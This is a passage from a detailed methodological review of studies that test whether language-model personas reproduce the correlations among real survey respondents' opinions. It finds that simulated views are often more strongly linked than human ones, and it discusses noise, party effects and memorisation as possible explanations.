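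The statistical model in the table is a Gaussian copula, which generates artificial respondents with chosen marginal distributions and correlations. It uses no information about language or what the questions mean, but it did as well as the best language model by copying the correlations in other employees' answers. A language model can still be useful when there are no human answers to the same questions, because a copula needs them. If a researcher already has those answers, a language model may add little.

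Simulated respondents with a good pattern score can also differ from real people in other ways. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to distinguish simulated respondents from real employees. Given one of each, it would pick out the real employee 99% of the time for a typical model, but it couldn't distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones.

When researchers predict individuals' answers, the equivalent ceiling is how well people reproduce their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

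### People, groups and repeated runs

Researchers compute a correlation across a set of cases, such as people, groups or repeated runs of a model. The same two questions can correlate very differently depending on which kind of case is used.

Suppose a town has three equally large neighborhoods. In the first, 60% of residents support closing the main street and 60% support funding the library. Both figures are 50% in the second neighborhood and 40% in the third. Within each neighborhood, people's votes on the two proposals are unrelated. The neighborhood averages correlate at 1. Across individual residents, the share voting for both proposals is (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.257, which gives a correlation of only 0.03. Someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that supporters of one proposal nearly always support the other.

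Real surveys show a similar gap. Williams and colleagues correlated the average answers of ten groups in the World Values Survey. Their score for shuffled data implies that the typical human correlation was about 0.78 in size, roughly four times the typical correlation between individuals in Suchecki and Florès's data. The questions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from averaging, which removes most of the individual variation and noise. With only ten groups, the averages can also vary along at most nine independent dimensions, however many questions the survey contains.

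Correlations across repeated runs of one model measure something different. Without a persona, the runs differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. Answers correlate if runs that give a conservative answer to one question also tend to give conservative answers to others. Libovický treats each run as comparable to one survey respondent, citing the view that a language model behaves like a collection of different agents. This is a substantial assumption, because a model's random variation may not resemble the differences between people.

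The correlations also depend on whether the model answers all the questions in one conversation. If it does, its earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so they can influence the later ones. If it answers each question in a new conversation, any correlation between its answers has to come from the persona. For example, suppose a persona gives only a person's age and party. Two people of the same age and party may differ in how religious they are, which would affect their views on both abortion and school prayer. In separate conversations, the model has no way of making the same simulated person religious both times. Without a persona, separate conversations should produce no correlations except by chance.

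Asking all the questions in a single session can create artificial links too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model that starts by answering 4 to positive statements may keep answering 4 to similar-sounding ones, even when these measure something different. They split their questionnaire into three or twelve separate calls for five models and 30 employees. With three calls, average scale scores changed by a standardized effect of 0.24 to 0.35, depending on the model. With twelve, the change reached 1.26 for one model, which is very large. They didn't test whether splitting also made the links more realistic.

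### Good single answers with a poor pattern

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model that matches people's answers to single questions also matches the pattern across questions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten overlapping groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives. They steered Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, either with a persona prompt for each group or with OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT fine-tunes a separate version of Phi-3 for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

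Fine-tuning matched the human distribution of answers to individual questions better than persona prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for persona prompting, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). However, persona prompting did better on the pattern correlations.

| | Pattern correlation | RMSE |
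|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human data | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods did better than shuffled data but fell far short of the ceiling. A pattern correlation of 0.158 means the simulated correlations account for only 2.5% of the variation in the human ones. Persona prompting better matched the pattern of the human correlations, and fine-tuning better matched their size, so neither was better overall. When Williams and colleagues averaged the questions within 12 broad topics, persona prompting's pattern correlation rose to 0.24, while fine-tuning's fell to −0.018. They suggest that separately trained versions may diverge in ways that disrupt the relationships between groups, whereas persona prompts all use the same model.

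These scores probably understate what better models can do, because Phi-3 is small and sensitive to question format. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answers by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Williams and colleagues used both orders equally to balance this out, but the shift suggests the model often wasn't responding to the content of the question.

The group-level correlations ignore the size of differences between groups, so if a persona prompt barely changes the model's answers, small quirks can determine the whole pattern. The design also can't show anything about individuals, because the model answered each question separately and no simulated person completed the questionnaire. The narrow confidence intervals cover only the randomness in the model's answers, and a different set of ten groups might have given quite different results.

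Libovický found a similar mismatch using repeated runs. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) answered 143 World Values Survey questions in a single session, without personas. Libovický varied whether the models explained their reasoning before answering, and whether they picked words at random or always took the most likely one. Libovický then compared the human and model patterns using the self-correlation distance, a rescaled Frobenius distance between their matrices.

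Mistral, a French model, with written reasoning and random sampling, was the setup closest to average US answers. On a 0-to-1 answer scale, its mean squared difference from the US averages was 0.022, the same as between the UK and Czechia. But its self-correlation distance from the US was 1.62, while distances between the six countries in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. In English, every setup with random sampling had a self-correlation distance of at least 1.17 from the US.

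A large distance could mean that Mistral linked the wrong questions or that it linked the right ones too strongly. Libovický also reports each matrix's norm, which is its distance from a matrix with no correlations. The norms and distances together give the cosine similarity:

similarity = (norm 1² + norm 2² − distance²) / (2 × norm 1 × norm 2)

The norm was 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for the US, so their similarity is about 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.88 for the US and the UK, and 0.85 for the US and Iran. If the published figures follow the standard definition, Mistral's pattern resembled the American one about as closely as Iran's did, and most of the distance between Mistral and the US came from links that were too strong in Mistral's answers.

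This changes how the models compare. Llama 3, from Meta, had a distance of 1.29 from the US, compared with Mistral's 1.62, and Libovický describes its structure as better aligned than Mistral's. Its links were about as strong overall as Americans', with a norm of 1.70, so it matched them better than Mistral did on strength. But it matched them less well on pattern, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.71. A model with no correlations at all would have a distance of 1.66, almost the same as Mistral's, despite having learned nothing about which opinions go together.

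Libovický argues that the setups with the best single answers often have the worst structure. Across all models, languages and countries taken together, larger errors in average answers went with smaller self-correlation distances, with a correlation of −0.39. But this trade-off appeared only in Mistral and Llama 3. For the other two models, EuroLLM and Qwen, the correlation was weakly positive.

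## Do models know which opinions tend to go together?

Language models have learned a lot about which opinions tend to go together, including opinions with no obvious connection. They judge the direction of a link much better than its strength. Small models matched people's patterns poorly in studies by Libovický and by Williams and colleagues, but those studies compared groups or repeated runs. A more direct test is to give a model some of a person's answers and ask it to predict another.

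### Pattern correspondence

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed four criteria that a model should meet before researchers use it in place of survey respondents. One of them, pattern correspondence, requires the model's answers to show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as comparable human data. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on this criterion using the 2016 American National Election Studies survey.

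The test covered eleven items: gender, race, age, education, churchgoing, patriotism, discussing politics, interest in politics, ideology, party and vote. For each respondent and each item, the researchers wrote out the person's real answers to the other ten as an interview and had GPT-3 supply the missing answer. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated, first using real answers to both, and then using real answers to one and GPT-3's answers to the other. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and works for categories with no natural order, such as race.

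On average, the associations were only 0.026 lower with GPT-3's answers, which the researchers called "a stunning correspondence". But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. Party and vote had an association of 0.48 among people and 0.37 with GPT-3's answers. Churchgoing and discussing politics were almost unrelated among people, at 0.01, but had an association of 0.14 or 0.18 with GPT-3's answers, depending on which of the two GPT-3 supplied.

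Some of the agreement is also an artifact. Every pair that included age had an association of about 0.2 in both sets of data. Cramér's V is rarely zero in a finite sample, even when two variables are unrelated, and it rises with the number of categories. If each year of age counted as a separate category, there were about 70 categories for 1,782 respondents, and chance alone would produce a value of about √(70/1,782), or 0.2. In that case, the pairs that included age, nearly a fifth of the total, would have matched even if GPT-3 had learned nothing about age.

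The result also depends heavily on the setup. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated the test on 500 respondents with 66 combinations of model, prompt, background information and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Argyle and colleagues' original data had a pattern correlation of 0.72. The 53 combinations that produced enough usable answers had correlations between 0.23 and 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The best one used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models such as GPT-5 mini did no better overall.

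A researcher with human data can use it to find a good setup. When Cummins picked the best setup using half of the respondents, it scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other. But someone who tried only one reasonable setup could have concluded that models capture the pattern well or that they barely capture it, depending on the setup.

### Predicting one opinion from another

Most of the eleven items describe who someone is or which side they are on, rather than what they think about an issue. Ma and Powell also pointed out that models in earlier studies might have succeeded by matching questions with similar wording. Their 64 statements covered enough topics to test links between statements that have little in common.

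GPT-4o had to predict a person's answer to one statement from their answer to another. With 64 statements to predict, 63 others to predict from and five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", this took 20,160 prompts. For each pair of statements, the study calculated the correlation between the answers given in the prompts and GPT-4o's predictions. It then compared these 2,016 correlations with those in the answers of 376 human respondents.

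The pattern correlation was 0.80. To check whether similar wording explained this, Ma and Powell used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Among pairs with dissimilar embeddings, the pattern correlation was still 0.77. Embedding similarity also correlated only weakly (0.12) with how strongly GPT-4o linked two statements.

Ma and Powell found some signs of a bias toward similar wording. GPT-4o usually ranked a link too high if it was weaker than the wording would suggest, and too low if it was stronger. But almost any imperfect ranking would show this pattern, because there is little room to rank the weakest links too low or the strongest too high.

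The larger problem was strength. Most of the human correlations were weak or moderate, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1.

Part of this exaggeration comes from the method, because best guesses overstate links, as in the library vote example. Suppose a forecaster knows that answers to two statements both average 3 on the five-point scale, vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3. The best estimate of the second answer then rises by 0.3 for each point on the first, from 2.4 to 3.6. The forecaster has to choose one of the five options, so these estimates round to 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. They correlate with the first answers at 0.89.

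| True correlation | Best predictions when the first answer is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Correlation between first answers and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | None |
| 0.3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.95 |

This method can hardly measure how strongly opinions go together, because even a perfectly informed forecaster would produce extreme correlations. GPT-4o's extreme correlations therefore don't show that it has learned the wrong strengths.

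A model could also reach a pattern correlation of 0.80 by knowing only the direction of each link, not its strength. The human correlations roughly followed a bell curve. If that curve is centered on zero, a model that gave 1 for every positive link and −1 for every negative one would score √(2/π), or about 0.80. Getting every direction right would still be impressive, since many of the links are weak. GPT-4o probably got some directions wrong and offset those errors by telling some strong links from weak ones.

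### Predicting real individuals

In a third study, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o three or eight of a real respondent's answers and asked it to predict that person's answer to another statement, the target. The given answers were either to the statements most similar to the target or to the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with it in the human data. Ma and Powell compared GPT-4o with a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, trained on other respondents' answers to the same statements.

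| Answers given | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 to similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 to dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 to dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

The figures are the share of answers predicted exactly, and chance was 29.4%. GPT-4o achieved about three-quarters of the random forest's improvement over chance without being trained on these respondents. Neither predictor got more than half the answers right, as one would expect if most opinions are only weakly linked.

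For 24 of the 64 statements, the random forest was more accurate when given three dissimilar statements than three similar ones. For those 24, switching from similar to dissimilar statements raised the random forest's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 0.8. GPT-4o can therefore use links between statements on different subjects, but it gained less accuracy from them than the data allowed.

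### Asking for the correlation itself

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate a correlation directly, instead of having it answer as an imaginary respondent. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* did this for 249 pairs of statements from a personality test, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". In the same study, 254 members of the public and 272 academics in psychology and related fields each judged about 30 pairs.

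| Who or what made the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 0.29 |
| Academics | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 |

The developers of PersonalityMap, a specialized neural network, trained it on the human correlations for almost a million other pairs. GPT-4o was more accurate than about 70% of the individual academics, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, was more accurate than about 95%. But *Comparing Human Experts and AI Systems at Predicting Personality Correlations* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the median of many academics' estimates outperformed both general-purpose models on most measures.

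GPT-4o's average error of 0.14 is far smaller than it would be if the model put most correlations near −1 or 1. The two studies used different statements, and this one's prompt told the models to consider that there might be no correlation. Still, the contrast suggests that GPT-4o has learned something about how strongly opinions are correlated, which its predictions of single answers don't show.

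### Predicting correlations from wording

Simpler programs can predict some correlations from the wording of the questions alone. Before modern language models, *Predicting Survey Responses* used text algorithms that reproduced much of the pattern of answers in management surveys but failed on a personality test. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, built a model that turns each question into an embedding and uses the similarity between two questions' embeddings as its estimate of the questions' correlation.

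Ordinary embeddings are bad at predicting which answers go together because they represent what a sentence is about better than whether it affirms or denies something. Hommel and Arslan started with a model that rated "I am the life of the party" as about equally similar to "I make friends easily" and "I keep in the background". They trained it first to give contradictory sentences negative similarities, and then on correlations from real surveys.

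They registered the model's predictions for a new set of questions before collecting any answers. The predictions correlated with the correlations in people's answers at 0.59 for single questions and 0.84 for whole scales, which average several questions about the same trait. The second figure relied partly on human help. *semanticfa* (2026) points out that the researchers reversed the embeddings of negatively worded questions by hand before averaging them, so the model didn't have to work out their direction.

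Similar methods work for values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings recover the main dimensions of a values questionnaire about as well as human answers do.

Success of this kind is hard to interpret because wording also affects people's answers. According to *What are we really measuring?*, correlations between questionnaire answers partly reflect the language of the questions rather than people's psychology. Someone who agrees that they worry a lot will probably also agree that they are often anxious, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. A model that predicts this link has learned about English but perhaps little about people. Links such as the one between opinions on climate policy and guns are better evidence that a model has learned about people, because the wording of the questions does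 little to help predict them.

### From single links to whole questionnaires

A model that can describe a link between answers may not reproduce it when it answers as many different people. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), using data from 816 people in China who had completed ten questionnaires. They gave models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each person's 20 answers to a test of five broad personality traits. The models then answered as that person on the other nine questionnaires, which covered subjects including anxiety, resilience and coping with stress.

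Gemini's correlations accounted for 92% of the variation in the human ones, equivalent to a pattern correlation of 0.96. This is much higher than GPT-4o's 0.80 in Ma and Powell's study, but that task was harder because it used single statements about unrelated political subjects. Liu and colleagues compared scores that average several questions, on traits that psychologists have studied together for decades. All the models also outperformed a program that relied on similar wording.

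Gemini made the links between opinions about 1.4 times too strong, so a human correlation of 0.30 would become roughly 0.43. The ratio was the same when Gemini answered each question in a separate prompt, so the exaggeration didn't come from Gemini keeping its answers consistent within a session. Larger exaggerations appear in simulated publics that answer political questions.

In their written reasoning, the models typically began by summing up the person in a sentence, for example as sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic. The models reproduced the pattern almost as well when Liu and colleagues gave them only this summary instead of the 20 answers. They seem to rely mostly on what kind of person someone is, and much less on the details of their answers.

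Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond words*, studied psychological needs and values using GPT-4o personas with varied personal and social characteristics. The personas completed an established questionnaire and a newly developed one, for which GPT-4o couldn't have seen any published results. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has "a set of implicit theories" about how different people would respond, and that it applies them fairly consistently to both questionnaires.

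According to *Beyond Words*, a blog post by the company Symanto, the 7,290 personas accurately reproduced the structure of people's basic needs, meaning which questions group together because people tend to answer them alike. This included needs that were new to the model. However, the personas under-represented minority worldviews and values associated with social change.

Questions can group together correctly even if too few simulated people want to change society. A researcher studying reformers or religious minorities could therefore get the right general structure but very few realistic examples of those people.

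### Have models memorized survey results?

Survey questions and results are widely available online, so a model might score well by recalling them. Hommel and Arslan warn that OpenAI's models have presumably seen many standard psychological questions in online studies and public collections. If so, tests that use those questions will overstate how well the models would do on new ones.

Models probably don't rely much on copying exact results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of real-world statistics, found no signs that two fairly small models had memorized its questions and answers. Ma and Powell reworded questions from the Pew Research Center and put them to new respondents, so the 2,016 correlations are unlikely to have been in GPT-4o's training data.

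GPT-4 has also predicted answers to questionnaires that no one had taken yet. In a study described in ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses study finds*, it wrote one questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual and another based on astrology, then accurately predicted people's average answers and the correlations between questions. But new questions can still be similar to old ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 produced questions resembling a personality test even when the researchers gave it a Bosch oven manual.

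More subtly, models may have learned published summaries and worked out the links from those. Pollsters regularly report how Democrats and Republicans answer each question. If one opinion correlates with party at 0.5 and another at −0.4, party alone implies a correlation of −0.2 between them. A model could therefore get the direction of most political links right by learning how each opinion correlates with party, without learning all 2,016 correlations between pairs of questions. Ma and Powell didn't compare GPT-4o with a rule based only on party, so it is unclear how much more GPT-4o has learned.

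This would still be knowledge, and people make similar inferences about each other. But it would fail for people whose opinions don't follow their party, and for new issues on which the parties haven't taken sides.

Testing a model on surveys conducted after its training can rule out memorized results, but the model can still infer answers from a person's party and ideology. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, and Argyle and colleagues also used it to predict how people voted in the 2020 presidential election. Given a description of each person that included their party and ideology, it predicted 89% of votes correctly. Its accuracy was 97% for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess, but close to chance, at 53%, for independents who leaned toward neither party.

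## Are simulated people's views more strongly linked than real people's?

In most studies that simulate individual respondents, the links between simulated people's answers are stronger than those between real people's answers, typically 1.4 to 4.6 times as strong. This pattern appears in American political surveys, in a European survey where the personas mention no party, and among simulated philosophers. Some of the excess might arise only because models lack the random error in people's survey answers. That would leave much of the excess in the American data unexplained, but it could account for much of the excess in the European data.

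### Three American surveys

Bang and colleagues compared simulated and real answers to three surveys. In the first, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second consists of 856 people's answers to 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, crime, free speech and help for the poor. In the third, 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in five areas.

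The researchers used Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba, Gemma-4-26B-A4B from Google and GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI. Each persona included a real respondent's demographics, party and ideology. The main measure was the average size of the correlations, ignoring sign, between answers on different subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care. The table shows each result as a multiple of the human value, so 1 would match it exactly.

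| Model and survey | Correlation between subjects | Gap between the parties | Variance explained by party | Spread within each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online workers | 1.73 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, online workers | 2.80 | 1.76 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
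| Gemma, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, online workers | 4.65 | 2.23 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio for correlations stayed between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance can't explain these results. If real people's opinions in different domains correlate at 0.12, the average that Baldassarri and Gelman found, then by the ratios in the table, simulated people's opinions would correlate at between 0.19 and 0.56.

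Links between questions on the same subject were less exaggerated, at 1.2 to 2.4 times their strength among real people. These links are already strong among people, which leaves less room to overstate them. The largest errors were in the links between opinions that have little to do with each other.

Party accounts for much of the excess. If party were the only link between two opinions, their correlation would equal the product of each opinion's correlation with party. It should then grow by the same factor as the share of variance that party explains. In six of the seven rows the correlations grew by less, which suggests the models exaggerated the links that run through party and lost some of the others.

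GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme result on every measure, but it answered all 14 questions in a single call, so its earlier answers could influence its later ones. Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini exaggerated links equally with either method, so the single call may not matter much. But Bang and colleagues didn't try separate calls with GPT-6.1-Sol, and they tested it on only one survey. The result is weak evidence that more capable models are worse, but it does show that a recent frontier model can still have the problem.

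Matching the human distribution of answers to each question doesn't remove the excess correlation. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that every question had the same marginal distribution as in a human sample. On the survey of online workers, correlations between views on different subjects were still 1.54 times too strong for Qwen and 2.43 times too strong for Gemma. Matching the answers within each party as well reduced these figures to 1.21 and 2.03. A client who checked Gemma's adjusted answers against published poll results, even broken down by party, would find no error but would still greatly overestimate how many people hold the full set of linked views.

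### Many models, one survey

Barrie and Cerina found the same problem across 28 models, which makes it less likely that the first three were simply unrepresentative. They gave the models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. For each of the 1,326 pairs of questions, they used a polychoric correlation, which estimates how closely two underlying opinions are related when a survey records each in only a few categories. They resampled the human data many times, filling in missing answers, to measure the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

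The simulated respondents' views were substantially more strongly linked than real people's, as measured by both the first principal component's share of the variance and effective dependence. Barrie and Cerina then held the persona traits constant, which removes the part of each link that comes from differences in those traits. This weakened the links much more among the simulated respondents than among people.

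An invented example shows what this means. If two opinions correlate at *r*, and each correlates with a trait at *a*, then the correlation that remains with the trait held constant is

remaining correlation = (*r* − *a*²) / (1 − *a*²)

| | Correlation between the opinions | Each opinion's correlation with the trait | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Simulated public | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

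Before the adjustment for the trait, the simulated opinions are much more closely linked than the human ones. Afterwards they are less closely linked than the human ones, because the trait accounted for nearly all of the connection between them. People's opinions are also linked for reasons that a short profile leaves out, such as religious upbringing or a bad experience with the police.

Barrie and Cerina also identified the main dimensions of disagreement in the human data and measured how much the simulated answers varied along each one. The models put too much weight on the leading dimension and lacked some of the secondary ones. A secondary dimension might separate economic conservatives with liberal views on moral issues from people with the opposite combination.

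Both American studies use the 2024 General Social Survey and demographic personas. But Barrie and Cerina covered far more models and questions, while Bang and colleagues added two other surveys and a measure of how consistently people answer.

### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers are a useful test because they disagree about many questions with no obvious connection to party politics. They have also thought about their views, so one might expect those views to fit together unusually well. For *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the profiles and published positions of 277 philosophers. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. The models then answered 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey, which asks philosophers whether they accept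 or reject positions such as atheism or physicalism (the view that everything is physical).

The six largest components explained 22.4% of the variation in the real philosophers' answers and 28% to 34% of the variation in the simulated ones. The gap is smaller than in the political surveys. The simulated answers to each question also varied less than the real ones. Shi and Haupt's project website puts the human variance at 1.8 to 3.6 times that of the models, while a draft of the paper puts it at 1.4 to 2.4 times. The two versions describe different methods for coding questions with several possible answers, which may explain the difference.

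The models' links between questions also matched the human data poorly, with pattern correlations between 0.02 and 0.16. Scores this low would normally mean that the models captured almost nothing about which positions go together, but here they are much weaker evidence than the results on variance, because the human data are sparse. Philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they skipped questions at random, only about 277 × 0.19², or 10, would have answered both questions in a given pair. The number would be higher if a few philosophers answered nearly everything, but it couldn't average more than about 53. Correlations from so few people vary a lot by chance, so even a perfect simulation would match them badly.

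Shi and Haupt also examined the links between philosophers' specialisms and their positions. The table shows how much more often specialists accept a position than other philosophers do, in percentage points.

| Specialism and position | The 277 philosophers | PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers | Average prediction of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient philosophy and an Aristotelian view of practical reason | 1.9 | 26 | 68.9 |
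| Philosophy of biology and a biological view of personal identity | 11.4 | No significant difference | 43 |

The first row shows a real link that the models exaggerated. The larger survey found a difference of 26 points, and the models' figure of 68.9 is more than two and a half times as large. The figure of 1.9 means very little, because the sample of 277 contained fewer than five specialists in ancient philosophy. Philosophy of biology is a better candidate for an invented link, since neither human source shows a significant difference, but only four of the seven models produced it.

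In GPT-5.1's answers, specializing in philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the view that personal identity over time is biological. Both mention biology, so a model relying only on the specialty's label would link them. But some strong stereotypes are accurate. In the larger survey, specialists in philosophy of religion were 61 points more likely than others to believe in God, and GPT-5.1 also reproduced that link.

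### Evidence from outside the United States

Party identity is unusually important in the United States, so over-constraint might have been specific to American politics. The largest test elsewhere is Suchecki and Florès's simulation of respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age, education and health, and their ratings of 21 personal values, but not their party or ideology. The simulated respondents answered 15 questions on topics including trust in strangers, immigration, religion and life satisfaction.

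The simulated answers had only about half as many effective dimensions as the human ones, which corresponds to correlations 1.9 times too strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.8 times too strong for GPT-5-mini. Each model answered every question in a separate call, so the correlations must have come from the personas. Gemini's answers varied more widely than people's on six of the 15 questions, so the simulated answers were not simply bunched together.

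The result pools all 28 countries, so it doesn't show whether the problem is equally serious in each. Suchecki and Florès also wrote every prompt in English, which could have weakened national differences.

Simulated people also show a stronger link than real people between what they believe and what they say they would do. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used two American surveys and one South Korean survey about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they were to share it. Language models answered the same two questions in separate prompts, using profiles that described each participant's background, attitudes and social contacts.

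| Survey | Participants | Correlation between believing and sharing among people |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 486 | 0.61 |
| Climate change, United States | 377 | 0.42 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 708 | 0.34 |

The models systematically overstated the correlation between believing a claim and sharing it. People sometimes share things they don't believe, perhaps because they find them funny or want to show which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A simulation in which people share only what they believe could therefore mislead someone studying how rumors spread. It would probably overestimate how much a campaign to correct false beliefs reduces sharing.

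The exaggeration was milder in Liu and colleagues' Chinese personality data, at about 1.4 times, perhaps because averaging several questions had already removed much of the random error from people's scores. Together, these studies make it unlikely that American political parties are the only cause, but their questions differ too much to rank countries by how badly models simulate their people.

### Do people just give noisier answers?

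Human survey answers contain random error, which weakens the correlations between them. A model that perfectly reproduced people's true opinions, without this error, would therefore show stronger correlations than the surveys do and seem over-constrained. On this view, simulated publics might be a better guide to what people think than the surveys are.

Noise in people's answers seems too small to explain the whole excess. If every question has the same reliability, removing all the noise would multiply the human correlations by 1 divided by that reliability. In the survey of online workers, most participants answered the same questions again ten days later. Their two sets of answers correlated at between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified with a party, so removing the noise would strengthen the human correlations by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. That is less than the excess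 for Qwen (1.73), and far less than for Gemma (2.80) or GPT-6.1-Sol (4.65). To explain GPT-6.1-Sol's result, the human reliability would have to be about 0.22. The true factor is probably below 1.3 to 1.5, because test-retest correlations tend to understate reliability.

The objection also assumes that models answer more consistently than people do, which is false for Qwen. Bang and colleagues calculated how well two independent answers from the same persona would agree (test-retest reliability) and divided this by the human value. The table gives the results after they matched each question's marginal distribution to the human one. The last column is the second divided by the first, which estimates how the correlations would compare if neither people's nor models' answers contained noise.

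| Model and survey | Reliability relative to people | Correlation relative to people | Estimated ratio without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online workers | 0.62 | 1.54 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 0.62 | 1.43 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| Gemma, online workers | 1.09 | 2.43 | 2.2 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.19 | 2.04 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 1.10 | 1.74 | 1.6 |

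Qwen's personas were much less consistent than people, yet their opinions were still too strongly linked. Noise in their answers made these links look weaker than they were, so Qwen looks more realistic than Gemma in the raw correlations but less realistic in the estimates that remove noise.

These estimates are rough. For the General Social Survey, the human reliabilities come from interviews two years apart, and many people could have changed their minds in between. This makes the models look too consistent compared with people, so the true noise-free ratios are probably higher. The correction also ignores chance variation in the average correlations.

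Bang and colleagues' data allow a more direct check. The researchers made Qwen's personas more consistent by raising the probability of each persona's most likely answers. Once the personas were about as consistent as people, their correlations were 1.6 to 2.1 times the human ones. These ratios are somewhat lower than the table's estimates but higher than Qwen's before the change. If a lack of noise had been the main problem, Qwen's correlations should then have matched people's.

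The evidence that Qwen's personas have more strongly linked views than people is weaker when their answers also match people's within each party. Their correlations were then 1.13 to 1.33 times as strong as people's, while two human samples can differ by a factor of up to 1.08. But the personas were also only 52% to 58% as reliable as people, so the links between their underlying opinions were probably still about twice as strong as people's.

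Missing noise explains part of GPT-6.1-Sol's result. Its personas gave nearly the same answers every time, making them 1.38 times as reliable as people. Dividing 4.65 by 1.38 leaves an excess of about 3.4. This is still the largest excess of any model, though it is also the only one that might partly result from answering every question in a single call.

Noise might explain much more of the gap in the European data. Random error weakens correlations, and weaker correlations mean more dimensions. Suchecki and Florès argue that unreliable answers affect how well a persona predicts a person's answers, but they treat the number of dimensions as a separate matter. The typical human correlation in their data was about 0.20, compared with 0.38 for Gemini, which they set to minimize random variation. If the human reliability were 0.76, one of the estimates for American issue questions, the human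 correlation without noise would be 0.26, and noise would explain about a third of the gap. If the reliability were 0.53, noise would explain the whole gap.

The comparison with GPT-5-mini is similar. Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas through it three times and found an average reliability of 0.825. Correcting for noise would raise its typical correlation from 0.36 to 0.44. The same correction would also raise people's to 0.44 if their reliability were 0.45, which is low for a survey question but not impossible. Their reliability on these questions is unknown because the European Social Survey respondents answered only once.

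Their test of predictability is more decisive. The information in the personas explained 19% of the variation in people's answers and 73% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's. After correcting both for noise, and assuming a human reliability of only 0.5, the figures are 38% and 88%. For noise to account for the whole gap, random error would have to make up over 75% of the variation in people's answers. So even if people's and models' answers are about equally interrelated after correcting for noise, a short profile still explains far more of the variation in simulated people's answers than in real people's.

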